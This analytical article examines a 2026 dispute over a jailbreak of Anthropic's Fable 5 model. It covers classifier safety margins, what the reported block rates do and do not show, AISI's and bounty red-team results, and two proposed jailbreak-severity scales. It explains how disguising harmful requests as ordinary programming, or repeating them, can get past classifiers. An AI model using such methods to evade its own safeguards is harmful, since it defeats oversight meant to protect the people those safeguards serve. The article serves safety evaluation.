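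Some officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer at present. The company had instead aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch the rest through monitoring. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

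Anthropic is right about that standard, since testers have found narrow jailbreaks in every leading model. But a narrow jailbreak can still justify a recall if it unlocks something dangerous enough. The disagreement depends on whether "fix this code" could have unlocked abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Neither side has shown publicly whether it could.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's main argument that the jailbreak was minor is that the reported technique reached a borderline task that the safeguards blocked only out of caution. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, which the company made wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

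Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, harmful requests score at least 0.7, and the system blocks everything above 0.4. A disguise that lowers every score by 0.2 gets some borderline requests through, but a harmful request still scores at least 0.5 and is blocked. A disguise that lowers every score by 0.4 gets some harmful requests through as well. The margin between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore protects against weak disguises but not strong ones. A demonstration that uses only a borderline request can't show whether the attacker's disguise is weak or strong.

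After the model's return, Anthropic published a more detailed policy with four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
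| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers obtained the kinds of help listed in the bottom half of this table. But it would be hard for a classifier to separate the second row from the third, because the request "fix this code" is the same whether the code contains an obvious flaw or one that only Mythos 5 could find. The classifier would have to judge how difficult the flaw is to find, which may require finding it first. A wide safety margin avoids this problem by blocking many easy cases along with the hard ones.

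### What the figure of over 99% shows

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company hasn't published the number of cases, how much the code and wording varied, or how many attempts it allowed per case. If it tried 200 attacks and one got through, the observed block rate would be 99.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would extend below 98%.

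In long tasks, it also matters when an attempt is "blocked". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's launch classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, also over 99%, but only after an average of 27 turns, by which time the model could have done useful work. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how early the new classifier stops the technique Amazon reported.

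Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Someone who repeats the Amazon experiment may get much the same result from the weaker model, unless its own safeguards intervene. Rerouting requests this way makes sense if the aim is to keep Fable 5's additional abilities from attackers. Success would then depend on how often users still get help that Opus 4.8 couldn't have given them, not on how many requests are blocked.

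Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, under 1%, the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. If the information is specific enough to help, a patient attacker could still succeed by repeating the request.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no rate. Moussouris had predicted this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she objects that routine coding and debugging are "the daily work of defense". The fix therefore partly conflicts with Anthropic's own policy, which lists debugging as a benign use that the classifiers are not meant to block. The loss is small when Opus 4.8 does the job equally well, and larger when a defender needs the stronger model.

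The table applies the five possible meanings of a fix to this evidence.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The reported prompt no longer works | Anthropic's figure supports this, if the test cases included the original prompts |
| The technique no longer works, for this request or others | Partial support, since the variety of the test cases is unknown |
| No attacker with a stated budget can get forbidden output | No published search of the new classifier with a stated budget |
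| No new safety gap, and harmless requests still get useful answers | Anthropic reports more false positives and has published no test for new gaps |
| All of this survives later updates | None, and Anthropic said it would keep adjusting the classifier |

### CAISI's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, could have supplied some of the missing evidence. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

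Even if Anthropic reports the praise accurately, the praise covers both versions, including the one that Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so it doesn't show that the fix made the new one better. Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI compared the two versions on the reported technique or on unseen variants.

CAISI's verdict doesn't seem to be public. In early December 2026, the summaries in the CAISI news list kept by NIST, its parent agency, included assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4, but none mentioned Fable 5. One possible reason is that officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reported order on June 26, four days before Anthropic announced CAISI's verdict. CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.3,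 which came out in August, so any such order either didn't last or didn't cover every model.

Future fixes may get more scrutiny. Anthropic promised to give the government staff, computing power and access to new safeguards for independent testing, though it didn't promise that anyone would publish the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the Financial Times reported that the White House was speeding up work on a regular approval process. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would help set and monitor its standards.

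### Whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic said on June 12 and June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Yet CNAS reports that AISI jailbroke the model within hours and extended the attack to agentic work within days. The system card shows how both accounts can be true.

AISI tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking, including finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, and were still trying when Anthropic released the model.

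The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks", and Anthropic's test tasks included writing ransomware and compromising a target system. AISI's attack did not meet this definition. CNAS defines the term more loosely, as added text that works on many different requests. AISI's attack might meet that definition for single questions, although CNAS doesn't call it universal. CNAS leaves out the word "sometimes" when describing the agentic result, which makes the result sound more complete than it was.

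"No universal jailbreak" was therefore accurate under Anthropic's definition, but it gave readers of the June 12 statement little idea of how far AISI had got. The claim also gained little support between June 12 and June 30, because the public could not use the model. The directive barred foreign nationals, so it probably interrupted AISI's work too.

The other tests before launch gave mixed results.

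| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a flaw in Firefox, and completed some simpler tasks |
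| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |

The automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, so Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger. The public bounty is less informative than its size suggests because participants attacked a different model, had no programming access for automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI's experts achieved more in a few days than these participants did in 1,000 hours, although the two groups had different targets and tools.

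These tests might all have missed the problem Amazon reported, because they started from tasks that were clearly offensive or at least dual-use, while Amazon's researchers asked for something that looks like ordinary programming.

### Two ways to score a jailbreak

During the dispute, officials and Anthropic had no common scale for rating jailbreaks by severity. Anthropic has since drafted one, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. CNAS had proposed a different scheme on June 26. The table compares the two schemes and includes what is publicly known about Amazon's technique.

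| What it measures | CJS | CNAS | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Flaws that weaker models also found |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality | Several flaws, but similar tasks |
| Length of the interaction | No separate score | Depth | Several steps, partly manual |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate score | Unclear |
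| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Key phrase widely reported |

Under CJS, an assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if one output is severe enough by itself, but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic said that every model it tried could reproduce the most serious output in Amazon's report. Amazon's technique would therefore probably score CJS-0, however widely it had spread, unless the assessor raised the level.

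That result depends on scoring the outputs in the report rather than what the technique could produce from other code. The policy behind the scale allows assessors to score what the technique could produce, since Anthropic says it would be concerned about a jailbreak that let Fable 5 reliably find flaws no other model can. An assessor would need to test the technique on difficult code before assigning a zero.

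Capability gain also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have scored high, but one that led a model to find it today would score zero, because every scanner detects it. Scoring this way is sensible for judging the harm from one jailbreak, but it also means that weak safeguards at one company can lower the severity of a jailbreak at another, since attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

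CNAS's scheme has no formula, but its depth axis separates answering one question from carrying out a long attack, a distinction that mattered in AISI's tests. CNAS would also have the government do the scoring. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on other developers' models. That would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic were arguing about a report that almost nobody else could read. But the proposal doesn't include a step for testing the fix. Anthropic would use CJS to decide how quickly to respond, and has promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

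### Bypasses and changes since the launch

Other people claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in the days after its launch. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied to one public claim by saying that the researcher had gotten the model past its refusals but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers. The company also said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general public information.

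Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, describes a test by 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks. On launch day, 0DIN ran its catalog of known jailbreaks against Fable 5, and 11 worked, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The drop suggests progress, but Anthropic's withdrawal of the model cut the test short, and Hall doesn't report how harmful the outputs were. The test also came before the fix, and running the same catalog again in July would have shown whether the new classifier stopped any of the 11.

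The evidence of bypasses after the fix is weaker. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reports that two days after the model's return, a researcher claimed on X to have jailbroken it again, but the article describes the story as a rumor. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A test that broad can compare models but can't isolate the effect of one change to the cyber classifiers.

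Fable 5.1, released in September, has safeguards meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but Anthropic now lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The newer model may therefore be permitted to produce much of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June. If so, repeating their experiment would no longer count as a jailbreak. AISI didn't get to test the new policy before launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.
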